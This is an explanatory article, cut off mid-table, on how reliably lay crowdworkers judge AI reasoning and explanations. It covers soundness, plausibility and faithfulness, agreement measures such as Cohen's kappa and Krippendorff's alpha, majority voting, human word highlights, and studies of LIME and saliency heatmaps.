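# How reliably non-expert crowds judge whether a model's reasoning is sound

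## What crowds are asked to judge and how their reliability is measured

In crowd evaluation of model reasoning, people without special training judge whether the reasons an AI system gives for its answers make sense. The judges usually work online for a small fee per task. The system may be a language model, which generates text, or a classifier, which sorts texts or images into categories. Researchers use the verdicts to compare systems and methods of explanation. Developers also use them in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people, or a reward model trained to predict people's ratings, rate highly. A verdict's usefulness depends on the question the judge answered and on how researchers score the reply.

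### Who the judges are

For two decades, many researchers recruited large numbers of lay judges through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for very small jobs. TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) reports that the service opened in 2005, that Amazon put its workforce at more than 500,000, and that a task often paid only a few cents. Amazon shut it permanently on September 30, 2026 (Amazon Mechanical Turk, *Closure FAQs*, 2026), so a good part of the published evidence on crowds describes a workforce that researchers can no longer hire in the same form.

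Prolific, Mechanical Turk's main rival, recruits people for research studies. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free-text answers from crowds. Of these 100, 53% had used Prolific and 47% Mechanical Turk. Their most common purpose, at 58%, was to evaluate model output.

Most of the remaining lay judges are freelancers and students. Researchers hire freelancers for longer stretches of work, often after a screening test, and can brief students in person. Whether these judges count as non-experts depends on the material. For example, a biology student is a non-expert when judging a legal argument, but not when judging an explanation of cell division.

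Crowds are attractive mostly because they are cheap and fast. Amazon Mechanical Turk advertised payment by the task, a workforce available around the clock, and human feedback to help "validate and retrain" machine-learning models. Quality is another reason to use them. Velutharambath and colleagues credit the spread of crowdsourcing in language research partly to a 2008 study by Rion Snow and colleagues, which showed that the pooled labels of several non-experts can match an expert's. Snow's tasks were short, such as rating the emotion in a headline, so the result may not carry over to judging a page of algebra.

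### What they look at

A highlight marks the words or image regions that serve as the reason for a label, while a written rationale is a short explanation in ordinary language. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, show one item both ways. It pairs a sentence about a race dog running on a track with the claim that the dog is running around his yard, and the correct label is "contradiction". A highlight would mark words such as "track" and "yard". The written rationale is "A race track is not usually in someone's yard", a fact that appears in neither sentence. Someone who sees only the highlight has to supply that fact, and two people may supply different ones.

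Crowds also produce much of the material that researchers compare models against. Wiegreffe and Marasović list 24 collections of human highlights. Crowdworkers alone made 15 of them, and students made one. Experts made or helped to make six, on subjects such as scientific claims, translation and alleged legal violations.

A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that a model produces before its final answer. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) distinguishes the trace from both the query and the answer. Researchers often split the trace into steps, for instance at sentence ends or blank lines. A judge can then rate each step, rate the whole trace, or point to the first mistake.

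The instructions given to workers vary more than what they judge. For *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019), workers on the Figure-8 platform saw two models' attention weights, the numbers that govern how strongly a model draws on each word. The workers said whether either display was a sensible explanation of the label and, if both were, which they preferred. They earned 61 cents for eight questions. For *NL-Eye* (2024), a test of reasoning about images, Mechanical Turk workers selected the written explanations that showed logical reasoning and clearly justified the correct choice. Neither "sensible" nor "logical" makes clear whether workers should check the reasoning, report an impression of it, or guess what went on inside the model.

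### Soundness, plausibility and faithfulness

Suppose someone asks a model to simplify 16/64. The model answers 1/4 and explains that it crossed out the 6s on the top and bottom.

The answer is right, but the reasoning is not sound. Sound reasoning needs true steps that support the conclusion, and crossing out matching digits is not a valid way to simplify a fraction. It would also turn 12/24 into 1/4, when the correct value is 1/2.

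Plausibility is whether the reasoning convinces a human reader. Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes. A mathematics teacher will reject this step, but a reader who hasn't simplified a fraction in decades may accept it because they remember that simplifying involves cancelling and see that the answer is correct.

An explanation is faithful if it reflects the reasoning that actually produced the answer. Readers can't determine this from the explanation alone, but an experiment might. If the model is asked to simplify 12/24 and replies 1/4, it probably does strike out digits, which would make its bad explanation an accurate description of a bad method. If it replies 1/2, it probably reached its first answer some other way.

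A better explanation of 16/64 is that dividing the top and bottom by 16 gives 1/4. This reasoning is sound, and nearly everyone will find it plausible, but it is still unfaithful if the fraction appeared many times in the model's training text and the model recalled the answer.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) objected that researchers kept conflating plausibility with faithfulness, and argued that people cannot judge faithfulness at all. They warned that a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that does not match the model's actual basis for it, may be worse off than a judge with no explanation.

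In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) distinguish faithfulness from soundness, which they call validity. A trace may reflect exactly what the model relied on and still be incorrect. To test validity, they recommend using mechanical checks wherever possible, such as redoing the arithmetic or running a proof checker, rather than asking whether the trace seems plausible. If developers follow that advice, human judges will be left with the reasoning that no program can check, and much of it will be hard for people to judge too.

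The term "faithfulness" can mislead readers of this literature. Lee and Hockenmaier found that it most often means consistency with the question and the earlier steps, which is a matter of soundness. They divide soundness into groundedness (the step fits the facts in the query) and validity (the step contains no error of inference or calculation). They also cite a finding that 51.8% of the correct answers on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, came with an invalid trace, so checking only the final answer does not establish that the reasoning is sound.

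Plausibility is whether readers find the reasoning convincing, so a lay panel can measure it directly if the eventual users are lay people. An expert can't overrule readers on whether they felt convinced. But the panel may misjudge soundness, because that doesn't depend on how readers react.

### Measuring agreement

Researchers often have no independent record of the right verdict, so they report inter-annotator agreement, the extent to which different judges give the same verdict on the same item. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two judges agree. It overstates their reliability when one verdict is much more common than the other, because two people who nearly always answer "sound" will agree on most items regardless of what they read.

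In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction, now known as Cohen's kappa. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) gives the formula:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed agreement, and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means the judges disagree systematically.

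Take two judges who read the same 100 solutions. Each calls 90 of them sound, and they agree on 84.

| | Judge B: sound | Judge B: unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A: sound | 82 | 8 |
| Judge A: unsound | 8 | 2 |

If the verdicts were independent, both judges would say "sound" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the solutions and "unsound" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Chance agreement is therefore 82%, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.11. Kappa is low despite 84% agreement because the judges rarely rejected the same solutions. The table shows that each rejected ten but only two were rejected by both, compared with the one expected on average if they had rejected solutions at random.

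Not all statisticians accept this correction. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that chance agreement is derived from an assumption about how judges would assign labels if they had no real agreement, rather than observed. Some coefficients fix the baseline at 0.5 for a yes-or-no question, which gives the same two judges a score of (0.84 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.68. The combination of high raw agreement and low kappa when one label dominates is called the kappa paradox, and it occurs in real data. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators answered "yes" to one question in only 11.8% of cases. Kappa was 0.411, while Gwet's AC1, which depends less on how common each label is, was 0.846.

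Both numbers are valid, but the rare verdict usually matters most in a study of flawed reasoning. Kappa shows that the two judges in the table hardly agree on which solutions are bad, a disagreement that the higher coefficients obscure. Kappa is easiest to interpret when the study also reports raw agreement and the share of each verdict.

Kappa in its original form needs exactly two judges. Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of them, copes with missing verdicts, and works for graded scales as well as for yes-or-no answers. It starts from disagreement:

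$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

with $D_o$ the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement to expect by chance. Using the two-label version in *RedactionBench* (2026), the table above gives 200 verdicts, 180 of them "sound" and 20 "unsound". Observed disagreement is 0.16. Expected disagreement is 2 × 180 × 20 / (200 × 199), about 0.181, and alpha comes to 0.12, almost the same as kappa. By custom, researchers want an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw tentative conclusions from about 0.67.

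Single judges often fall short of that, but averaging their grades can raise reliability. The annotators in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* had an alpha of 0.571 for individual grades on a five-point scale. The average grade of a panel reached a reliability of 0.802 on a related measure that also runs up to 1. This means that another panel of the same kind would probably produce similar averages, not that the averages are correct. These statistics also don't measure whether a judge would give the same grade a week later. Sen, Samory and colleagues, in *What Human Rationales Tell Us about Machine Explanations*, raise that as an open problem for highlights: "Would the same human give the same explanation twice?"

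### Measuring accuracy

Two judges who call every solution sound agree 100% of the time and catch no errors. Kappa is undefined in this case, because chance agreement is also 100% and the formula divides zero by zero. A shared misconception can also make judges agree on wrong answers, and it is harder to notice. If both judges accept the crossed-out sixes and both reject a correct but unfamiliar method, their kappa can be 1 even though they are wrong about both items. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar warning about replacing human judges with language models. Models and people may seem to agree simply because similar biases affect them, so the human verdicts may need validating too.

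Researchers measure accuracy against a gold label, the verdict they treat as correct. They may get this label from experts or a mechanical check, or create it by planting an error in a sound solution. A judge's detection rate is the share of flawed items they flag as flawed, and their false-alarm rate is the share of flawless items they wrongly flag.

Measuring a judge's reliability requires both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. Suppose that 10 of 100 solutions contain an error. A judge who accepts everything is right 90% of the time but has a detection rate of zero. Another judge flags 6 of the 10 flawed solutions and 18 of the 90 flawless ones, for a detection rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. This judge is right on only 78 of the 100 solutions, and three out of four flags are mistaken. The second judge is still more useful for finding errors, because a flagged solution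 is more likely than average to contain one. A judge who flagged solutions at random would, on average, have equal detection and false-alarm rates, so the gap between the two shows an ability to tell good reasoning from bad.

Some studies ask judges about answers instead of reasoning and report a false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that judges accept as correct. A high rate means that judges miss many errors. Despite the similar name, this is different from the false-alarm rate.

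### Pooling several verdicts

Since one crowdworker costs little, researchers commonly hire several per item and take the majority verdict. Let *n* be an odd number of judges, each right with probability *p*. If they err independently, the majority is right with probability

$$P = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^{k} (1-p)^{n-k}$$

The formula adds up the chances of every outcome in which more than half the judges are right. With five judges, that means three, four or five of them. If each is right 75% of the time, the chances of those outcomes are about 0.264, 0.396 and 0.237, so the panel is right about 90% of the time. The mathematics goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who applied it to juries in 1785. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, a panel of five is right about 32% of the time, and adding more such judges lowers that figure further.

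Majority voting can easily amplify judges' leniency and make them worse at catching flaws, even when they do well overall. For example, lenient judges might each detect 40% of flawed solutions and wrongly flag 20% of flawless ones. A majority vote among five of them would reduce false alarms to about 6%, but it would also reduce detection to 32%.

These figures assume, among other things, that all judges are equally skilled. If a panel has one judge who is right 95% of the time and four who are right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 80% of the time. That is better than any of the four weaker judges but much worse than the strong judge alone.

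Independence is the assumption more likely to fail, because judges read the same items and some items mislead nearly everybody. Suppose judges are right 95% of the time on half the solutions, where the errors are obvious or absent, and 55% of the time on the other half. Their average is still 75%, but a majority vote of five would be right about 80% of the time, not 90%, because it gains almost nothing on the hard half. If every judge missed exactly the same flaws, the panel would do no better than one person.

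Crowd members' judgments may also not be independent. If five workers paste an item into the same chatbot, their answers provide little more information than one. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in July and August 2025, admitting only participants with approval ratings above 98%. They flagged 8% of the Prolific participants and 83.7% of those on Mechanical Turk for writing answers with a language model. On Mechanical Turk, 40.8% of participants also shared closely related internet addresses, a possible sign of one person running several accounts. Xu and Malkin relied on signs such as pasted text and had no confirmed cases to check their flags against. Their survey also asked for written opinions about drones, and people are more likely to use a language model for that than for clicking "sound" or "unsound",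 so the rate among people judging reasoning could be quite different.

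## Marking which words justify a label

Marking the words that justify a label is one of the simplest ways for people to record their reasons. Annotators don't have to write anything, and researchers can compare two people's marks word by word. *ERASER* (2019), a widely used benchmark, combines seven datasets of such highlights and scores models partly by how closely their highlights match the human ones. This treats the human highlights as correct, which is reasonable only if another person would have marked much the same words.

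### Agreement on labels and on words

In *Explaining Why*, Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues (2022) asked 332 Prolific workers to judge the same ten film reviews, totalling 2,254 words. Participants labelled each review positive or negative, then marked the words that supported their label. All lived in the US or UK and had approval ratings of at least 95% on earlier tasks. They earned $10 for a session that took a median of 33 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned them to different versions of the instructions and interface, and compared 18 people per version.

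Participants almost always agreed on the label. Krippendorff's alpha was 1.0 for six of the reviews in every version and at least 0.8 for the other four. Alpha for the marked words averaged between 0.28 and 0.35 in the versions that varied only the instructions, far below the customary minimum of 0.67.

Participants marked different words in one short negative review. In the part of the experiment that tested the interface, everyone marked "worst", but only half of those who could drag the cursor across several words marked the whole phrase "worst movie I have seen". Participants also disagreed about whether to mark the closing joke, which indirectly condemns the film by saying it would be worth watching only if all other films had been destroyed.

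The typical participant marked about 12% of the text, but the amount varied widely. Under one set of instructions, a quarter of participants marked less than 8.8% and another quarter more than 18.2%. Changing the wording of the instructions made no significant difference, even though one version asked for "ALL" the suggestive words and another for "ONLY" those that would suggest the same sentiment in other reviews.

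Changing the tool made a large difference. The median was 14.2% when people could drag across a phrase and 5.7% when they had to click each word separately, although both groups could mark any words they liked. It fell to 4.5% when people had to click and the instructions asked for "words" instead of "words and phrases".

Just removing the dragging tool did not make people more consistent (alpha was still 0.29), but alpha rose to 0.38 when the instructions also asked only for words. Some of the disagreement is therefore about where a phrase begins and ends, but most of it has another cause.

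Larger groups gave more consistent results. Sullivan and colleagues counted how many people marked each word and compared the counts between sets of instructions. The correlations were between 0.56 and 0.65 with three people per group, and between 0.91 and 0.95 with 18. HateXplain, a widely used dataset of about 20,000 social media posts, has only three annotators per post, so its highlights may depend heavily on who did the task. Hiring more people is expensive, since marking words as well as labelling took about 2.5 times as long as labelling alone.

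### Recruitment and instructions

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, tested how much the choice of workers matters. They gave Mechanical Turk workers the correct label for a sentence from a film review, or the correct answer to a commonsense question, and asked them to mark the words that supported it. The instructions warned that submissions with no marks would be rejected. On the commonsense questions, about 17% of submissions from workers with approval ratings above 80% had no marks, compared with about 1.7% from workers rated above 95%.

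At every rating level, even the highest, some workers marked only the first word or scattered their marks over punctuation and words such as "the" and "is". Some workers with Amazon's Master qualification, which the company awarded for consistent success, also did poor work throughout.

Chiang and Lee then hand-picked reliable workers and compared seven versions of the instructions. In most versions, workers marked words that "support" the label or are "critical" to it. In one, they marked each word whose removal would make them less confident in the label. That version produced the shortest highlights, covering 21% of the average review sentence, compared with 29% to 45% for the others. It also produced the highest agreement on the reviews, though not on the commonsense questions. Showing workers sample highlights did not improve agreement.

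The instructions even changed which explanation method scored best. Integrated Gradients and the simpler Gradient method both estimate how strongly each word affects a classifier's output. Integrated Gradients scored higher against highlights from the removal wording, with a kappa of 0.47 versus 0.42 for Gradient. It scored lower when workers had instead seen sample highlights of long phrases, with 0.34 versus 0.41 for Gradient. The classifier and the methods were the same in both comparisons.

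Users of a benchmark often can't check for such effects. Chiang and Lee reviewed the seven datasets in *ERASER* and found that none documented both the workers' qualifications and the detailed instructions.

### Careless work or several good answers

Low agreement could mean that annotators were careless, or that the text contains several sets of words that would each justify the label. Suppose a review calls a film dull, overlong and badly acted. Any one of these complaints justifies the label "negative", so two careful readers may mark different ones.

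The empty submissions show that carelessness explains some of the disagreement. Sullivan and colleagues' participants may also have been careless, even though their labels were nearly unanimous, because someone can recognise a hostile review at a glance and still mark words hastily. But careful specialists disagree too. In *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023), two legal experts marked the passages that justified outcomes in 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. One marked an average of 485 words per alleged violation and the other 373, and their choices differed enough that the researchers worked with them to classify the reasons for disagreement.

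*LiTEx* (2025) offers some support for the idea that there can be several good answers. Two annotators received 201 pairs of sentences, each with its label and a written explanation, and marked the words that supported the explanation. On average, the words both chose made up 0.889 of all the words either chose. Their overlap with the dataset's original highlights was lower, at 0.659 and 0.712. People may agree well on the words once they know which reason to look for. However, two annotators on one project may also share habits that a crowd does not.

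Agreement also rises when annotators start from the same draft. For *Learning to Explain* (2026), two people checked highlights that a language model had made in film-review sentences, and alpha reached 0.84. That figure doesn't show that they would have chosen the same words unaided, because both may have simply accepted the model's highlights.

The gap between agreement on labels and agreement on words also depends on the material. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an alpha of 0.42 for HateXplain's labels and 0.49 for its highlights, so annotators agreed on the words at least as much as on the labels. For a Portuguese dataset with two expert annotators, the figures were 0.75 and 0.62. Expertise may have raised agreement, but those experts also had a simpler choice, between two labels instead of three.

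A more direct test would be to show new readers only the words each annotator marked. If readers reached the same label from either set, both sets would be sufficient. The removal wording cannot establish this, because deleting "dull" from the imaginary review leaves two other complaints, and a reader would be just as sure that the review is negative.

### Scoring a model against human highlights

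Researchers usually score a model's highlight by its overlap with a human one. Precision, *P*, is the share of the model's words that the person also marked. Recall, *R*, is the share of the person's words that the model also marked. A common score, token F1, combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose annotators A and B each mark 10 words in a 100-word review and have 4 in common. They treat 88 of the 100 words alike, but alpha is only about 0.34, close to what Sullivan and colleagues observed. A model that marks exactly the same words as A scores 1.0 against A. Against B, its precision and recall are both 4/10, so it scores 0.4. Other highlights give different results:

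| Words the model marks | Score against A | Score against B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's 10 words | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| The 4 words both people marked | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| All 16 words either person marked | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

No highlight can average more than 0.77 against these two people's highlights. A score of 0.7 may therefore be close to the best possible, but readers can't tell unless the researchers also report how well people score against each other.

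Another measure, intersection over union (IoU), is the number of words two highlights share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard, 2023) counts a highlight as a match if this ratio is at least 0.5. A and B don't match each other, since 4/16 is 0.25. Under this cut-off, a model that marks only their 4 shared words matches neither of them (4/10), while one that marks all 16 words matches both (10/16). Muscato and colleagues also give a formula for IoU-F1 that has no cut-off and equals token F1, so two papers can report different quantities under the name IoU-F1.

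These measures treat every word as equally important. Sen and colleagues illustrate the problem with the sentence "He's not too bad", where a person marks "not", "too" and "bad" as the reason for a positive label. One model marks "not" and "bad", and another marks "too" and "bad". Both models get the same score, though the second leaves out "not", the word that makes the sentence positive.

Overlap with human highlights is at best evidence of plausibility. Benchmarks such as *ERASER* also score highlights by faithfulness, for instance by checking whether the model makes the same prediction from the highlighted words alone. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) points out that human highlights may themselves do poorly on such checks, so a model that imitates them may score higher on overlap but lower on faithfulness.

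Researchers still use overlap. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) describes strong overlap as "a good indicator that sensible rationales have been selected". The usual way to combine human marks is to keep only the words that a majority marked, but *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) favours keeping every word that anyone marked, at least for hate speech, because the disputed words helped the model classify posts.

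Muscato and colleagues argue for graded highlights, which weight each word by how many people marked it. In the short film review, "worst" would get full weight and the rest of its phrase would get less. They trained classifiers on both kinds of highlight and concluded that graded ones generally do better, but the results were mixed. For one type of classifier, the best graded version raised token F1 from 0.65 to 0.68 on the English posts but lowered it from 0.75 to 0.66 on the Portuguese comments. Graded highlights may help most where annotators disagree most, but two datasets are too few to establish that.

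### Demographic differences

If people mark different words, a gold highlight may also reflect who the annotators were. Jakobsen and colleagues collected labels and highlights for two sets of reviews and one set of commonsense questions from 744 Prolific workers. The workers were divided equally among six groups by age (under 36 or over 37) and ethnicity (Black, Latino or White). The researchers compared highlights only on the 522 items where all six groups chose the same label, to avoid confusing disagreement about words with disagreement about labels.

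White annotators' highlights were on average the most similar to those of other groups, and young Black annotators' were the least similar, especially on the reviews. The highlights of 16 language models also tended to match older and White annotators best. The gap between a model's best-matched and worst-matched groups averaged about 0.05 in token F1, while the average score was only 0.29, so group differences were real but small compared with the general mismatch between models and people. Each group supplied only one person per item, so these averages over many items cannot show that a group would read any particular text differently.

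*Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) uses HateXplain to compare how well models match human highlights on posts about different groups, and proposes a training method to make the match more even. The groups are those the posts target, so the paper doesn't show whether annotators from those groups would mark different words.

### Extracts as a check on workers

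Asking workers for evidence can improve their labels even if nobody uses the evidence. In *Why Is That Relevant?* (McDonnell, Lease and colleagues, 2016), Mechanical Turk workers judged whether web pages were relevant to a search query. In one version of the task they gave only a verdict, and in another they also had to paste in two or three sentences from the page that supported it. Five workers judged each of 700 pages in each version. 54% of the pages were relevant according to the gold labels, which came from TREC, a US evaluation programme for search technology.

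| | Verdict only | Verdict and extract |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between workers (Fleiss' kappa, for more than two judges) | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of one worker | 65% | 80% |
| Accuracy of five workers' pooled verdicts | 86% | 92% |

McDonnell and colleagues ignored the content of the extracts when they calculated these figures. They suggest that having to find an extract makes people think harder, and that it discourages cheating because supporting a random verdict takes about as much work as doing the task honestly. The requirement added little time once workers had practice, as those who completed at least 20 tasks averaged 29 seconds with the extract and 27 without.

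Some of the gain might have come from differences in who did each version of the task. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020), in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, note that both versions paid the same, so some workers may have avoided or abandoned the one that looked slower. Experience doesn't seem to explain the result. In the 43% of the data that wasn't later lost, experienced workers did a similar share of the tasks in both versions. Their accuracy was 63% without the extract and 78.5% with it, and less experienced workers improved almost as much.

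One relevant extract is enough to show that a page is relevant, but an irrelevant extract doesn't show that the rest of the page is irrelevant. Kutlu and colleagues still required extracts for both verdicts, because workers might otherwise have chosen "not relevant" to save effort.

McDonnell and colleagues also discarded verdicts whose extracts had little in common with other workers', which raised the accuracy of the pooled verdicts from 92% to 96%. But Kutlu and colleagues report that this filter lowered accuracy in their own 2018 study. It may work best when the task leads careful workers to the same passage, such as the first suitable one on the page. In Sullivan and colleagues' experiment, people who marked different words nearly always gave the same label, so such a filter would have discarded mostly good labels.

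## Judging a classifier from what it highlights

Programs can also produce highlights, by estimating which words or image regions most influenced a classifier's prediction. People then use these highlights to judge the classifier rather than the text. A classifier that labels a film review negative because of the word "dull" is probably working as intended, but one that relies on the reviewer's name may fail on reviews by other people.

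In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced a program of this kind, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). They reported that people with no training in machine learning could use it to pick the better of two classifiers and to improve a bad one, but later studies have been less encouraging.

### How LIME finds influential words

LIME doesn't need access to a classifier's inner workings. It makes thousands of copies of a text, removes random words from each, and records the classifier's output for every copy. *LIME*, a 2016 blog post about the method, gives the example "I hate this movie", which yields copies such as "I hate movie", "I this movie" and "I hate". LIME then fits a simple formula, *g*, which predicts the classifier's output by adding up a weight for each word that is present. It chooses the weights that minimise

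$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

Here *x* is the original text, *z* is one of the copies, and *z′* is a list of ones and zeros recording which words that copy keeps. The classifier's output is *f(z)*, so the squared term is the formula's error on that copy. The factor $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for copies closer to the original, so errors on them count for more. A cap on the number of words with a weight keeps the explanation short.

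Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.9 probability of being negative if it contains "hate" and 0.5 otherwise. The best formula is 0.5, plus 0.4 if "hate" is present, so LIME highlights only "hate".

Researchers can check a highlight by deleting the words in it. In the blog post, a classifier gave one forum message a 0.57 probability of being about atheism, and LIME gave the header words "Host" and "NNTP" weights of 0.14 and 0.12. Without those words the probability fell to about 0.31, a drop of about the sum of the two weights. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME on classifiers they had limited to ten words per review, so they knew which words mattered. LIME found more than 90% of them. It is less dependable when the effect of one word depends heavily on the others, because it only adds up a separate weight for each word.

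### Crowdworkers and the newsgroup classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The header word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. A classifier can score well on these posts by learning such quirks, but they don't help it classify other text. The researchers trained another version after deleting many of the misleading words, and tested both on web pages about the two subjects.

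| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup messages | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original messages | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on the cleaned messages | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Mechanical Turk workers saw six messages with both classifiers' highlights side by side and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. Each classifier's highlights covered at most six words per message. The workers knew the basics about religion but were not machine-learning experts. The highlights came from either LIME or a simpler method that removes influential words one at a time. The messages were either selected at random or chosen to cover as many important words as possible. Each of the four combinations of highlighting method and message selection had 100 workers.

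Workers were good at finding the better classifier in all four conditions, and did best with LIME and the varied selection. Most said they chose it because its highlighted words had more to do with the subject. Someone who looked only at accuracy on the newsgroup messages would have chosen the wrong one. But all 400 workers judged the same pair of classifiers, and the difference between them was easy to see once the header words were visible, so the experiment can't show how often crowds would succeed with other pairs.

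In another experiment, workers improved the worse classifier by deleting words. Ten workers each saw ten messages with up to ten highlighted words per message, and marked the words that the classifier should ignore. The researchers retrained it separately for each worker and gave each new version to five more workers. After a third round, they had 250 classifiers. On average, these did much better than the original on the web pages, after about 11 minutes of work per classifier. Later workers also made up for poor choices by earlier ones.

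These workers agreed far more than people usually do when marking the words that justify a label. With the varied selection, they deleted an average of 200 words, 174 of which were each deleted by at least half of the workers. It is probably easier to agree that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism than to agree on which of several complaints makes a review negative.

### Graduate students and the snow

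The judges in the best-known test of LIME were 27 graduate students, not crowdworkers, and all had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad image classifier on photos in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not. It learned to call an animal a wolf if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture.

The students saw ten predictions, eight of them correct. The classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart, then answered again after seeing which parts of each photo LIME highlighted.

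| | Before the highlights | After the highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The highlights clearly drew attention to the snow. But nearly half of the students had already suspected it, and no comparison group looked at the photos twice without the highlights. The students had also learned about this type of fault in their courses, so the result is weak evidence about lay judges.

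### Predicting what a classifier will do

Picking out an odd word is easier than understanding a classifier. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out that a highlight helps people understand a model only if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning and people learn something from it. One way to test what they learn is to ask them to predict the model's answers.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations helped 32 undergraduates predict a classifier's answers. All had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. In one version of the test, students studied 16 examples with the classifier's answers and then predicted its answers to new ones. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and made the predictions again. In the other version, students predicted how the classifier would respond to an altered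 input. Half of the classifier's answers to the new examples were wrong, so students couldn't do well just by working out the right answer.

Without explanations, students correctly predicted the classifier's output on film reviews about 63% of the time. LIME raised this by 1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from about −9 to +11. On a table of personal records, where the classifier predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, LIME raised the students' accuracy from about 71% by 11 points, and the interval excluded zero. Four other explanation methods produced no clear improvement on either kind of data when the two versions of the test were combined. The study was small, so it doesn't rule out a moderate benefit for text.

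One of the film reviews shows how a highlight can fail. The classifier rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, but switched to negative when the researchers replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid". LIME had highlighted all three original words, but their weights were below 0.04 against a baseline of 0.91, too small to suggest that replacing them would change the rating. Only 7 of 13 students predicted the switch after seeing an explanation from LIME or another method.

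The students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the classifier "thought what it did". LIME had the highest average rating on both kinds of data, even though it hardly helped with text. Ratings did not predict success either. On the reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. A developer who asks people whether an explanation is good may therefore learn little about whether it helps those people.

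Crowdworkers' preferences between highlights have the same limitation. Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, compared a text classifier trained with human highlights to one trained without them. Judges preferred the first classifier's highlights. This is evidence that the training made the highlights more plausible, but the judges could not tell whether the highlights were faithful.

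### How lay readers interpret coloured words

Text highlights often mark more influential words with darker shades of a colour. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether lay people read the shades as intended. Fifty Mechanical Turk workers each saw 150 sentences from online reviews and rated from 1 to 7 how important one word in each sentence had been to the model. The researchers had assigned the shades at random, so a word's shade was unrelated to its meaning.

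The shade had by far the largest effect on the ratings, so workers mostly understood the colouring. Ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters, perhaps because longer words have a larger coloured area. They were lower in long sentences and rose gradually as workers went through the task. Workers also rated strongly positive or negative words higher than neutral ones of the same shade. Schuff and colleagues suggest that people partly answered the easier question of how important the word would be to them.

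Some of the workers' comments support this. One gave a red full stop only 3 out of 7, unsure why it "would be important, even though the AI coded it as red color". A faulty classifier may well rely on punctuation, so doubting that a full stop matters is a poor way to inspect one, even if the doubt is reasonable for sentences in general. Someone who discounts strange highlights will miss the faults that highlights are best at exposing.

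Word length and sentence length again affected the ratings of 25 German speakers who judged a fact-checking system. Word length also affected ratings in a third study, which used Integrated Gradients scores from a real classifier instead of random shades. In that study, replacing the colours with a small bar above each word removed this effect but left most of the other distortions.

### Highlights for wrong predictions

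Highlights might also help people notice when a particular prediction is wrong. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested this for image classifiers in 19 studies, each with 50 Mechanical Turk workers. In one task, workers saw a photo and a heatmap, which colours the regions that counted towards the prediction, and said whether they thought the prediction was correct. The researchers hid the names of the predicted categories so that workers had to rely on the heatmap. GradCAM adds heatmaps to an existing classifier, while BagNet is a classifier that produces its own.

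| Heatmap and subject | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GradCAM, bird species | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet, bird species | 75.6% | 57.6% |
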